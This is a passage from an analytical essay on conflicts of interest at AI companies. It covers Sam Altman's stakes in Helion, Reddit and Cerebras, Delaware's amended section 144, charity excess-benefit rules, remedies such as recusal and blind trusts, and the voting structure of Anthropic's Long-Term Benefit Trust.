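A questionnaire that asked only about direct shareholdings would miss the connection between SoftBank and Helion. Altman could presumably have answered that he owned no shares in SoftBank. Even a complete list of his investments would have included Helion but not Helion's other investors, so it would not have seemed relevant to a negotiation with SoftBank. The Journal's article in Mint mentions that Altman recused himself from OpenAI's decisions about Helion, but the recusal did not apply to SoftBank's investment in OpenAI, because that investment formally had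 nothing to do with Helion.

Before SoftBank invested, the connection consisted only of Altman's request, which no register would show. To find out about it, the board would have had to ask him whether he, or any company he partly owned, was seeking money or business from SoftBank. A chief executive could reasonably answer that question before every large negotiation, since it takes only a minute.

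Searches of this kind return too many connections in a small industry. If each of Altman's 400 companies had 20 other investors, up to 8,000 investors would be two steps away from him, and the board would get a warning about nearly every venture fund in California. The board needs to rank the paths by how much money could flow along them. If SoftBank's backing raised Helion's $5.4 billion value by 1%, Altman's 31.5% stake would gain $17 million. If he owned 0.1% of a $1 billion start-up, the same 1% rise would earn him $10,000, which is too little to justify delaying a $40 billion deal.

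### Signs of informal control

Informal influence may leave no stake or contract to chart, so a board has to look at behaviour, which is much easier to misread.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The board reverses a decision soon after private calls with an outsider | The caller gave the directors facts they lacked | Minutes that record the new facts |
| An outsider has board papers, or hears about votes before the staff do | A contract gives the outsider observer or information rights | Whether the papers go beyond what the contract allows |
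| The chief executive clears new directors with a supplier | The company needs the supplier's cooperation and wants to avoid a quarrel | Whether the company has ever appointed someone the supplier opposed |
| Directors settle important matters by phone or in disappearing messages | They fear leaks or lawsuits | Whether they write down the decision and the reasons afterwards |
| The company keeps renewing a poor contract with the same partner | Leaving would cost more than staying | A written comparison with other offers |

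OpenAI showed most of these signs in November 2023. Sutskever's disappearing email shows that the fourth sign can mislead, because in that case secrecy protected the board's independence from the chief executive.

Reversals after private calls also need to be compared with how often the calls happen. Suppose a board has reversed itself ten times, and eight of the reversals came within a week of a call from its largest investor. If the investor calls in three weeks out of four, chance alone would produce seven or eight such coincidences. If it calls in one week out of ten, the probability of eight coincidences is less than one in a million. Even then, the investor may call mainly when the company is in trouble, which is also when boards change their minds. A company secretary who logs outside contacts about pending decisions would give the board the numbers for this test, as long as the directors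 report their calls honestly.

### How the AI cases surfaced

| Tie or act | Began | Became public | Through | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky's ties to the Amodeis while he was on OpenAI's board | 2017 | 2017 | Disclosure by his grant-maker | 0 |
| Brockman's interest in Altman's family office | 2017 | May 2026 | Litigation | 9 |
| Altman's legal ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund | 2021 | 2024 | Press, using regulatory filings | 3 |
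| Shivon Zilis's children with Musk | 2021 | July 2022 | Press | Under 1 |
| Altman's request that OpenAI's board explore working with Helion | Late 2022 | May 2026 | Litigation | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's full exchange with Altman about new directors | November 2023 | May 2026 | Litigation | 2.5 |
| Altman's request that SoftBank invest in Helion | By January 2025 | April 2026 | Press | Over 1 |
| The size of Tesla's sales to SpaceX and xAI in 2025 | 2025 | May 2026 | Prospectus | About 1 |
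| The sums due on Valor's chip leases | October 2025 | May 2026 | Prospectus | Under 1 |
| Altman's proposal that OpenAI put $500 million into Helion | Early 2026 | April 2026 | Press | Under 1 |

Musk's lawsuit revealed the oldest undisclosed interests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* described Brockman's ties to Altman as deeper than previously known, although Altman, Brockman, Musk and Musk's adviser had known about the family-office interest for nine years. It became public because Musk had the money and the motive to sue, and most companies have no opponent with both.

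The gaps for the two prospectus entries are short partly because, under Item 404, a first registration statement covers only about three financial years. A deal that ended before then would not appear. The table also includes only ties that have become public, and those still hidden would lengthen the typical delay.

None of the entries is attributed to an audit. But auditors report their findings on related parties to the audit committee, so they may have found some of these ties, or others, without the public learning of them.

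### Whether insider deals predict trouble

An investigator learns little from finding a related-party deal by itself, because such deals are common. *Economic Consequences of Auditing Standards* found that 46% of the American companies it sampled had disclosed at least one. The average amount was 0.86% of a company's assets, and 0.09% at S&P 500 companies.

Kohlbeck and Mayhew (2010), in *Valuation of firms that disclose related party transactions*, found that in 2001 investors valued S&P 1500 companies that disclosed related party transactions significantly lower than those that did not. The disclosing companies' shares also did slightly worse afterwards. This does not prove that the deals destroyed value, because weak companies may make more of them.

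Kohlbeck and Mayhew (2017), in *Are Related Party Transactions Red Flags?*, looked at accounting restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. They collected data by hand on companies' deals with their own directors, officers or large shareholders in 2001, 2004 and 2007. Companies that made such deals were more likely to restate later, even after allowing for size, growth, profit and the quality of governance. These companies also paid their auditors less. The researchers suspect that self-interested managers make such deals and also shop for a less demanding audit.

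Jorgensen and Morley (2017), in *Discussion of "Are Related Party Transactions Red Flags?"*, offered another explanation. An auditor who sees an insider deal may search harder and find more errors, in which case restatements would be a sign of better auditing. The lower fees count somewhat against this, since harder work should cost more, but fees also depend on bargaining. The study could not show who had discovered each error, information that would have helped decide between the two explanations. The SEC doubled the disclosure threshold from $60,000 to $120,000 in 2006, so the 2007 data leave out some smaller deals that would have been disclosed in earlier years.

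The timing of insider deals seems to matter more than their total amount. Ryngaert and Thomas (2012), in *Not All Related Party Transactions (RPTs) Are the Same*, found no general link between a company's volume of insider deals and its profitability or value. Deals that began before the other party became an insider were harmless or beneficial. Deals that began afterwards were associated with lower profitability and a higher risk of financial distress, and share prices fell significantly when companies first disclosed them. This makes sense, because a supplier who later joins the board negotiated the original contract as an outsider.

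By this test, OpenAI's agreements with Helion belong to the worrying group, because Altman already ran OpenAI and chaired Helion when the companies signed the first agreement in 2024. Tesla's recent battery sales to xAI also belong to that group. Valor's first two leases are harder to classify. xAI signed them as a separate company, but Antonio Gracias was already a director of SpaceX, which took over the leases.

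The chief executive's character may also matter. *CEO Narcissism, Related-Party Transactions, and the Limits of Disclosure*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Anwer Ahmed and three co-authors, describes a study of S&P 1500 companies from 2011 to 2022. Insider deals were associated with better performance under the least narcissistic chief executives and worse performance under the most narcissistic, though strong board oversight reduced the harm. The study measured narcissism by the prominence of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report and by pay relative to the next-highest-paid executive. This measure is crude and would be useless for Altman, whom OpenAI paid $66,000 in 2024.

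There is better evidence that publishing the review process helps. Since 2006, Item 404 has required companies to describe how they approve insider deals, which a few already did voluntarily. In *Economic Consequences of Corporate Governance Disclosure*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Ole-Kristian Hope and Haihao Lu compare these companies with those that started because of the rule. The companies that had to start cut their insider deals by more, and the return investors demanded on their shares fell. Investors were most reassured by a written policy, a formal committee and a detailed description. OpenAI has not published its own policy.

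These studies all cover listed companies, and most of the deals in them are small. Valor's three leases total $20.2 billion, about 1.2% of SpaceX's market value of roughly $1.7 trillion at the offering price. That share is 13 times the S&P 500 average, and it would be higher measured against SpaceX's assets, which are far smaller than its market value.

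## Deciding on a transaction in which a leader has an interest

Once a board knows about a leader's interest in a deal, it still has to decide whether to sign. Ruth's AI company has two bids to cool its data centre, $115 million from the cooling firm in which she owns a fifth and $100 million from a rival. Suppose five of her board's eight members can judge the bids freely. The other three are Ruth, Daniel (whose savings are in her fund) and a director who sells pumps to the cooling firm she part-owns.

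### Taking the cooling contract through the board

Ruth starts by disclosing her interest in writing. Her colleagues need to know not just that she has shares in a bidder, but that she owns 20% of it, that the contract might add $8 million to her wealth, and whether she has borrowed against the shares. They also need to know what she has already done, such as suggesting the firm. By the time a board hears of a deal, staff may have spent months with one bidder because the chief executive mentioned it.

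An honest disclosure can be incomplete. In 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. Tech Brew reported that at the 2026 trial he admitted to an indirect stake through an investment by Y Combinator. He may have thought, as many people would, that the senators were asking only about shares he owned himself. A disclosure form that asks about both direct and indirect interests removes that excuse.

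Ruth should then stay out of the talks as well as the vote. She knows the most her company would pay, and if the cooling firm learned that figure, it could raise its bid to match. She therefore also needs to lose access to the files. If nobody else understands cooling, the negotiators can send her written questions and show the directors her answers. These steps do not stop a deputy from guessing what she would like.

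The five disinterested directors, or a committee of them, now take over the decision. They need the power to refuse the contract and advisers whom Ruth did not choose. An adviser who earns $2 million if the contract goes ahead and $200,000 if it doesn't will probably support it. The company can also appoint the committee too late, when Ruth has already agreed a price and the directors must either accept it or start a dispute.

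The committee has a genuine rival bid, which is about the best evidence of a fair price it could get. Ruth could prevent a fair comparison early on by having the specification require a pump that only her firm makes. When there is no rival bid, the committee can pay for a valuation, but a young company's value depends heavily on forecasts, which its managers usually supply. If they assume sales will grow 30% a year rather than 20%, forecast sales after five years are almost 50% higher.

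If the committee picks the more expensive bid, the minutes should give a reason that someone can check, such as that the cooling firm can deliver four months sooner and each month of delay would cost $6 million. Writing only that "the directors found the contract to be in the company's best interest" is safer in a lawsuit because nobody can prove it wrong, but for the same reason nobody can check it.

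A year later the committee should check whether the equipment did arrive four months sooner. It also needs to approve changes to the contract. If Ruth's staff agree to six extras at $4 million each, the price rises from $115 million to $139 million without any single extra looking large enough to mention to the board.

### Section 144 and entire fairness

If a shareholder sues over a conflicted deal, a Delaware court may apply its strictest test, *entire fairness*. The defendants must then show a fair price and fair dealing, which covers how they started, timed, negotiated and approved the deal. The leading case is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal, which owned just over half of UOP, bought out the other shareholders at $21 a share. Two men who sat on both companies' boards had used UOP's own data to work out that Signal would do almost as well at $24, but they did not tell UOP's other directors.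 The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not fair dealing, and added that the result might have been different if UOP had let a committee of outside directors negotiate.

Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law used to do much less. According to Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity and Overhauls Rules Governing Conflicted Transactions* (2025), the old version did not say what duties an interested director owed, and judges worked that out case by case. The legislature rewrote the section in March 2025. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), a court can no longer award damages against an interested director or officer, or undo the deal, on account of the conflict if

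- disinterested directors who know the material facts approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence,
- disinterested shareholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote, or
- the deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

Entire fairness therefore remains for insiders who used neither of the first two routes, as Croke Fairchild's *Delaware Enacts Senate Bill 21* (2025) explains.

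On Ruth's board, the votes of three of the five disinterested directors would be enough. If they knew about her stake and took reasonable care, a court would not ask whether $115 million was a fair price. Recusal is good practice in Delaware, but the act does not require it for this protection. Ruth may propose the deal, negotiate it and even vote on it, as long as the directors know about her part and enough of the disinterested ones agree.

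If five of the eight directors had a stake, the company would need a committee of at least two disinterested directors. The full board decides who qualifies, so the conflicted majority can choose who judges the deal. Under the act, a director is disinterested only if they have neither a material interest in the deal nor a material relationship with someone who does, so Daniel would not qualify. At listed companies only, directors who pass the stock exchange's independence test are presumed to be disinterested. Anthropic's directors have been able to use this presumption since the company listed in November 2026, but OpenAI's cannot.

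The change was larger for controlling shareholders. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court let them avoid entire fairness review of a buyout by accepting both an independent committee and a vote of the other shareholders from the outset. Its 2024 decision in *Match Group* extended this requirement to other deals that give a controller a special benefit. The 2025 act requires only one of the two, except when the controller takes the company private. The company also no longer has to set up the committee before talks begin, according to BCLP's *Delaware Adopts Safe Harbors for Conflicted Transactions* (2025).

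Under the act, anyone who can choose a majority of a company's directors is a controller, so the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group regardless of its share of the profits. A contract between the two would need a committee of Group directors with no material relationship to the Foundation. Most of the Foundation's directors sit on both boards, so the Group might have few directors who qualify.

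Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder of Clearway Energy, challenged Delaware's new law in a lawsuit over Clearway's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder. He argued that the legislature took away powers that the state constitution gives the Court of Chancery and wiped out existing claims, Mondaq reports. On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments, according to Reed Smith. The unanimous decision, *Rutledge v. Clearway*, addressed only the constitutional questions, not whether Clearway had overpaid or whether the law was wise. The law also covers deals made before it passed, unless someone had sued by 17 February 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025).

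The main argument for the new law is predictability, which Klehr Harrison (2026) says the legislature wanted to restore. Directors who follow the steps now know their legal position, whereas the dispute over Elon Musk's pay at Tesla lasted seven years. The argument against the law is that the steps work only if the people taking them are independent, and formal tests of independence miss many social ties, as Hwang and Kim found. When the tests missed such ties, a judge could still review the price, a useful safeguard that shareholders have mostly lost.

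### The tax rule for charities

OpenAI began as a charity, and federal tax law has a separate test for deals between a charity and its insiders. Section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code covers public charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as one. The section taxes an *excess benefit*, which is any value an insider receives from the charity beyond what the charity gets in return. Insiders include the chief executive, the directors, anyone else who had substantial influence over the charity in the past five years, and their close relatives. A company is also an insider if these people together hold more than 35% of its votes.

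If Ruth's company were a charity and she owned 40% of the cooling firm, the $15 million overpayment would be an excess benefit. The firm would have to repay it with interest and pay a 25% tax, or $3.75 million. If it did not repay in time, it would owe a further 200%, or $30 million. A director who approved the deal knowing that it broke the rule would owe 10%, capped at $20,000 per deal. The directors who were supposed to stop the deal therefore risk a much smaller penalty than whoever gains from it.

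A charity is legally presumed to have paid a fair price if people without a conflict approve the deal in advance, rely on data about comparable deals, and write down their reasons at the time. The Treasury's regulations are stricter than Delaware's law in two ways. The insider may meet the deciding group only to answer questions, and must leave before it debates and votes. Nobody who works under the insider's direction counts as free of conflict.

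Altman's 31.5% stake in Helion is just under the 35% threshold, if his share of the votes matches his share of the stock. But the rule adds insiders' holdings together, and Greg Brockman also owns Helion shares. If Brockman and other insiders together held another 3.5 percentage points, Helion itself would count as an insider.

It is less clear whether the rule applies to contracts signed by OpenAI's business arm. The regulations cover benefits that a charity provides through a company it controls, and define control as owning more than half the stock by vote or by value. The Foundation had 26% by value after the restructuring, but it appoints the whole board, and lawyers could disagree about which of those facts determines control.

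### OpenAI's conflict policy

In March 2024, when OpenAI's new board ended its inquiry into Altman's dismissal, the company announced that it was strengthening its conflict of interest policy. It also added board committees and an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors. OpenAI never disclosed what its audit committee found about insiders' conflicts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI’s Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*. The House Oversight Committee has asked for every version of the conflict of interest policy since 2015.

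OpenAI's tax filings had said that members of the public could ask to see its conflict of interest policy, but WIRED reported in January 2024 that the company had refused WIRED's request and no longer gave out such documents. Policies of this kind contain few secrets, and the Internal Revenue Service publishes a sample for new charities. Under the sample, a person with an interest in the deal may explain it but must then leave, the board looks for a better offer from someone without a conflict, and the minutes record the alternatives and the votes.

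OpenAI's conduct gives some idea of its policy. The board evidently wants to approve the final terms when Altman has a stake. Unless the board made exceptions for him, the policy does not forbid new outside investments, since he joined Helion's funding round in January 2025 and co-founded Merge Labs the same year. It also does not stop him from proposing deals with companies he has invested in, as he did when he asked OpenAI to put $500 million into Helion.

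If OpenAI lists its shares, it will have to describe the policy in its registration document, which it must publish at least 15 days before it begins presenting the shares to investors, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*.

### The Reddit agreement

On 16 May 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay for access to posts on Reddit, the discussion site, for use in ChatGPT and other products. Altman had once sat on Reddit's board and owned 8.7% of the company shortly before it listed that March, according to Robison (2024). In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) disclosed that he was a shareholder and said the partnership was "led by OpenAI's COO", Brad Lightcap, "and approved by its independent Board of Directors".

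Two years later, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the court that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman said the talks came out of mediation after a threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to join because he had the most context, GeekWire reported. According to Reuters, he testified that others were in the room with him and that the board had decided it would approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

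A person who is in the room for a negotiation has not recused himself from it, in the usual sense of the word. Altman was describing taking part under supervision, followed by a board vote. That is a real safeguard, and it would probably satisfy section 144 if the directors knew the size of his stake, since by his account they had asked him to take part. It would not satisfy the sample charity policy, at least if he also spoke to the directors while they were deciding.

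The 2024 announcement and the 2026 testimony can both be true if Lightcap led the talks and Altman helped. But anyone who read the announcement would have assumed that Altman had stayed out of them. The company disclosed his shares but not his role, which readers needed to judge how well the safeguard had worked.

Altman gained mostly from there being a deal at all. Reddit's shares rose 11% in late trading on the news, which made his stake worth about $750 million, TechSpot reported. About $74 million of that came from the evening's rise. The contract was worth $200 million in total, according to GeekWire. If he had talked OpenAI into paying $50 million too much, his 8.7% share of the extra would have been only about $4.4 million. So when the board checked the final terms, it guarded against the smaller temptation. The larger one was to reach a deal with Reddit, and a negotiator can do a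 lot to bring that about.

OpenAI may well have wanted the deal anyway. It was facing a possible lawsuit, and its competitor Google had recently bought similar access for a reported $60 million a year. If OpenAI's $200 million covered three years, it paid about $67 million a year, close to Google's price. The directors therefore had a good comparison, although the public record doesn't show whether they used it.

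Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, according to Hindustan Times. Taylor was defending a system he runs, but he was under oath and is among the people best placed to know what Altman told the directors after November 2023. He could not speak from experience about the earlier board, which felt it knew too little. In a letter to the SEC, Republican attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing". Altman told the court that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself as appropriate, and his lawyers called Molo's questions "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". The jury's verdict did not resolve the dispute.

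### The Cerebras deal

Altman's interest in the chip maker Cerebras was much smaller, at $3.2 million by the end of 2025. In its prospectus, Cerebras values its contract with OpenAI at more than $20 billion, compared with the $10 billion that Molo asked Altman about. The prospectus says that the contract is for 750 megawatts of computing capacity and that the two companies will also design future models and hardware together. OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

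The court's figure for Altman's stake dates from the end of 2025, before the companies announced the deal in January 2026 and Cerebras listed in May, so it probably understates the stake's later value. But even if his shares had become ten times as valuable, they would have been worth $32 million, less than 1% of his fortune of about $4 billion. At the court's figure, the stake was to him roughly what $80 is to someone with $100,000. A sensible committee could have noted it, decided that it was too small to matter, and let him work on the deal. If a company treats every small holding as a crisis, people will soon fill in its disclosure forms carelessly.

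Stepping aside would have helped little, because Brockman, the next most senior person, has held Cerebras shares too. Everyone below those two reports to one of them, directly or through others, so no manager can run the negotiation independently when both leaders have an interest. The disinterested directors have to run it themselves or hire somebody to do so.

### Proposing the deal and supervising the people who judge it

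By his own account, Altman's recusal from OpenAI's dealings with Helion covered the decision to proceed and the approval of the final terms. Under that definition, a chief executive can still come up with the deal, recommend it to the board, choose which staff look into it and ask about their progress. Altman could therefore recommend Helion to the board in 2022 and still tell the court that, in the 2024 agreement that followed, he was "recused from it on both sides".

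Shivon Zilis distrusted a Helion proposal even though Altman and Brockman had abstained. She thought it was "super out of left field" compared with the other deals the board considered, according to Local News Matters. Her testimony describes a conflict that affected which deals the board discussed. Abstaining from the vote does not fix this, because the board still cannot consider rival energy suppliers that the company never approached.

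The staff who assess a deal face much the same choice as Daniel. A manager who owns 0.001% of Ruth's company would gain $150 by stopping the overpayment, but if objecting carried a 1% chance of losing a promotion worth $100,000, it would cost her $1,000 on average. She may speak up anyway out of professional pride, but a company's main safeguard shouldn't depend on employees being willing to lose money.

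Altman's position makes the problem worse because he is chief executive of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Molo asked Altman whether he could dismiss himself if he stepped out of line, and that Altman resisted the question before replying, "I have no present intent of doing so". The directors can dismiss him, but they depend largely on his staff for the information they need to decide whether they should.

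A board can partly limit a leader's influence over such a transaction. It can require a leader who wants a deal with a company in which they have an interest to write to a board committee before anyone starts work on it. The committee then asks whether the company needs the product or service at all, and who else sells it. OpenAI, for example, could have asked other fusion companies for offers. Staff assessing the deal report to the committee until it has decided, and the committee, rather than the chief executive, sets their bonuses for that year. The committee can also hire outside engineers for technical questions on which the leader has strong opinions. These measures are slow and somewhat insulting, so they make sense only when the leader's gain is large.

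#### When the process produces a refusal

OpenAI turned down the Helion investment that Altman proposed, which a merely obedient staff would have approved. It is unclear how the refusal happened. If the audit committee stopped the deal, the policy worked, but if the finance department stopped it because the company was short of money for side projects, a similar proposal might be approved in a better year. OpenAI later signed an electricity agreement with Helion, so the refusal did not end the conflict of interest.

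Refusals can also be temporary. In May 2018 a committee of independent directors at the American broadcaster CBS rejected a merger with Viacom. The Redstone family controlled both companies and wanted the merger. A legal settlement that September brought six new directors onto CBS's board, and the companies merged in December 2019.

The public can't tell how often OpenAI rejects deals in which its leaders have an interest. OpenAI did business with nine companies in which Altman had a stake, and one refusal is known, but journalists hear about few proposals that don't lead to a deal. OpenAI could publish the number of insider proposals that its audit committee received, approved, changed and rejected each year without naming the companies.

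### Recusal, selling, blind trusts and bans

| Remedy | Does it remove the financial interest? | Where it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal | No | Occasional deals, or small stakes | The leader can still propose deals, and the staff know what they own |
| Selling the stake | Yes | Shares that trade on an exchange | Large stakes in private companies |
| Blind trust | Only after the trustee has sold what the leader put in | A mixed portfolio of listed shares | The leader remembers what went in |
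| Ban on outside holdings | Yes | Before hiring, or for new investments | Fewer people may want the job |

Recusal works better for Taylor, whose role at OpenAI only occasionally overlaps with his own company, than for Altman. Securing energy is such a large part of Altman's job that if he recused himself from everything that could affect Helion, including deals with its competitors, OpenAI would need another chief executive for much of its most important work.

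Selling is the cleanest remedy when a conflict of interest comes from listed shares, but Altman sold his Reddit stake too late for the 2024 agreement. Insiders commonly have to keep their shares for about six months after a listing, and the deal came only eight weeks after Reddit's listing, so he probably couldn't have sold in time. He could have stayed out of the talks, or promised to give away whatever he gained from the announcement.

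Altman's stake in Helion is too large to sell quickly. If all of Helion's latest $500 million funding round had gone to buying his shares, he would have sold about a tenth of his stake, and Helion would have received nothing for its research.

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the assets and does not tell the owner what they are. This suits politicians with ordinary portfolios, because the trustee gradually replaces the original shares until the owner no longer knows what they own. US government ethics rules therefore treat officials as still having an interest in whatever they put into the trust until the trustee has sold it. A trust that held a third of Helion would not be blind in practice, because hardly anyone could buy the shares and Altman would know that the trust still owned them.

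A ban works best when a board adopts it before a conflict exists. Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019 and put $375 million into Helion in 2021. A rule against new investments in possible suppliers, adopted when he took the job, would have limited him to his earlier, smaller Helion holding without forcing him to sell anything. It would also have kept him out of Helion's 2025 round. A board could write such a rule in a paragraph, with exceptions for index funds and for money that the leader has no say over.

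Such a ban would have cost Altman a great deal, so OpenAI would probably have had to compensate him, and giving him shares in the company would have created another conflict of interest.

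## Ownership and board structures meant to resist conflicts

Every method of handling a conflicted deal depends on directors who can reject the deal and keep their seats. The five disinterested members of Ruth's board would be little use if she could replace them at the next annual meeting. Elon Musk has the power to choose SpaceX's directors, while Anthropic and OpenAI have each given that power to a separate body that is supposed to put the public purpose first.

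### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public interest against profit, but the law makes them accountable only to shareholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company created the trust to fill this gap.

Anthropic's trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. It has no authority over employees, and a spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that it could not remove the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The four directors it elects could, because a majority of a company's board may dismiss its managers. To remove him, the trust would have to persuade those directors or replace them with people who agreed.

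When Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, became an Anthropic trustee, the company wrote that existing trustees choose new ones after consulting it, and that trustees have no financial stake in it. Under the original design, trustees served one-year terms. "Consulting" suggests that the trustees have the last word, but they would probably hesitate to appoint someone the managers disliked.

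A trustee who must have no stake in the company cannot own its shares, but she may still be paid a fee. In the formula for Daniel's silence, her *e* is zero because she owns none of the company. She loses nothing when it overpays for chips, so any fee she feared losing would outweigh her share of the loss. But her fellow trustees decide whether she stays, so *p*, the chance that annoying the chief executive would cost her the post, should be low.

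Anthropic intends to have five trustees, but by the summer of 2026 there were only three, according to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust. The three were Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust; Fontaine; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Kingston thought they covered foreign policy and the economy well, but the danger of losing control of AI less well. If three trustees decide by majority, two people can choose most of the board of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Paul Christiano, one of the early trustees, is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation.

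### Five classes of share

Anthropic separates the right to profits from the right to vote. The table follows the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
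| T | The trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, called Founder LLC (one share) | No | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Amazon and Google hold nonvoting Class N shares, which generally become Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. This stops a cloud supplier from voting on the directors who will negotiate with it, but doesn't reduce the pressure from supply contracts. Each founder holds about 240 million shares, or 3.2% of Class A after the listing, which implies roughly 7.4 billion Class A shares. At the offer price Anthropic had some 13 billion shares outstanding, so around two-fifths of its stock is nonvoting.

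Anthropic's first draft prospectus left control with the trust, and a later draft added the founders' share, called Class F, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The share has no expiry date, and issuing new stock does not dilute it. A majority of the founders decides how to cast all of its votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

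The founders also vote their own Class A shares, which give each of them 1.6% of the total, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. So together they have about 61% of the general votes, while owning 9% to 13% of the company, depending on whether one counts shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

### Who wins a dispute over a director

Suppose the trust wants to remove a director from one of its four seats because she keeps approving expensive contracts with a supplier, but the founders and the public shareholders want her to stay. The trust can remove her because only its shares carry votes on that seat.

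Suppose the public shareholders want to remove a director from one of the other three seats for the same reason, but the founders back her. She keeps her seat by about 61% to 39% even if every outside shareholder votes against her. The trust has no vote on her seat. If it agrees with the public, it can only rely on its four directors to outvote her when the next contract comes to the board.

If four founders support her and three oppose her, the four direct the whole Class F share. With their own Class A votes, they have about 56.5% of the vote even if everyone else opposes them, while owning only about 7% of the outstanding shares. The two Amodeis would need two other founders to reach that majority.

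If one founder left, the remaining six could split three to three. Legal 500 reports that in a deadlock, the Class F share votes in proportion to everyone else's votes. The two groups of founders would roughly cancel each other out, so outside shareholders would decide. This is one of the few situations in which public shareholders could choose a director.

The trust's majority on the board may be narrower than four to three. When Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. Kingston thinks Anthropic was probably counting Daniela Amodei among them, and thezvi also notes that one of the trust's seats is complicated. If they are right, one of the four directors who are supposed to restrain the chief executive is his sister, though both writers are outsiders relying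 on public documents.

Another of the trust's appointees, Jay Kreps, left in May. Financial Express's table of insiders' holdings lists six directors, so his seat may still have been empty at the listing. With six directors voting, the trust would need four of them to dismiss the chief executive. The trust could solve both problems by filling Kreps's seat and replacing Daniela Amodei, if she does hold one of its seats, but it would have to do so before a crisis.

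### Who can change the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's lawyers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described how the trust could be amended. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, in the early years, with the directors. A supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this "a kind of failsafe" for investors and said the required supermajority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

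Before the listing, one threshold in the company's charter was 85% of the votes, excluding the trust's own, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, by ailabwatch. Another route required the consent of the founders and of set fractions of the preferred shareholders. The founders held about a quarter of the Class A shares just before the listing. If their share of the vote was roughly the same, reaching 85% would have required votes from some of the founders and most of the investors.

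Thezvi concludes from the full prospectus that after the listing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees vote through their Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity.

The employees therefore decide any dispute between the trust and the founders over the trust's own powers. The trust loses if they side with the founders, and its powers stay as they are if they side with it. Public shareholders have at most 39% of any vote that includes the founders' share, so they cannot force a change by themselves.

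Anthropic's employees can settle a dispute by voting under rules that everyone knew beforehand, whereas OpenAI's staff decided a similar one in November 2023 by threatening to leave. Linking votes to charitable pledges also weakens the selfish motive a little. If an employee has pledged $10 million of stock and a safety delay lowers its value by 10%, the charity loses $1 million and the employee's own savings are unaffected. But employees who pledged a lot usually own a lot more stock, and people who have worked for the founders for years may trust them over three trustees they have rarely met.

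The trust could also act first. Only a "continuing" founder has a vote in Founder LLC, Financial Express reports, and the Class F and Class E shares both lapse once enough founders have left. If a founder whom the board dismisses counts as having left, the trust's directors could in principle end the founders' control by dismissing most of them. That would be so damaging that it is hard to imagine outside an emergency, but it would mean that each side could, in an extreme case, take away the other's power.

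After the founders' share lapses, the directors will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report on the news site KSL. An outsider who bought up shares would need several annual elections to replace the directors elected by shareholders, and would still not have a board majority while the trust existed.

### The ties that remain at Anthropic

Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board that supervises her brother, also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq ordinarily requires independent directors to choose nominees and set executives' pay, but exempts controlled companies from both requirements. Controlled companies must still have an independent audit committee, which reviews deals with insiders.

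The usual argument for the exemption is that a majority owner has the power to choose good directors and a strong financial reason to do so. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects a majority of its board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The trust has that power but, by design, no financial reason to use it well. The person who benefits from the exemption is a founder. SpaceX's exemption likewise lets Antonio Gracias, whose firm leases chips to SpaceX, sit on the committee that handles pay and nominations.

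Daniela Amodei's committee seat may add little to her influence, because the founders can already elect whomever they like to the three board seats the trust does not fill. It would matter more if the trustees, who are few and part-time, came to rely on the committee's suggestions for the four seats they fill. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director, a post that normally includes running the board's meetings when managers are absent. He can make sure the directors discuss the chief executive without Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, in the room.

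#### The chief executive's votes over charity shares

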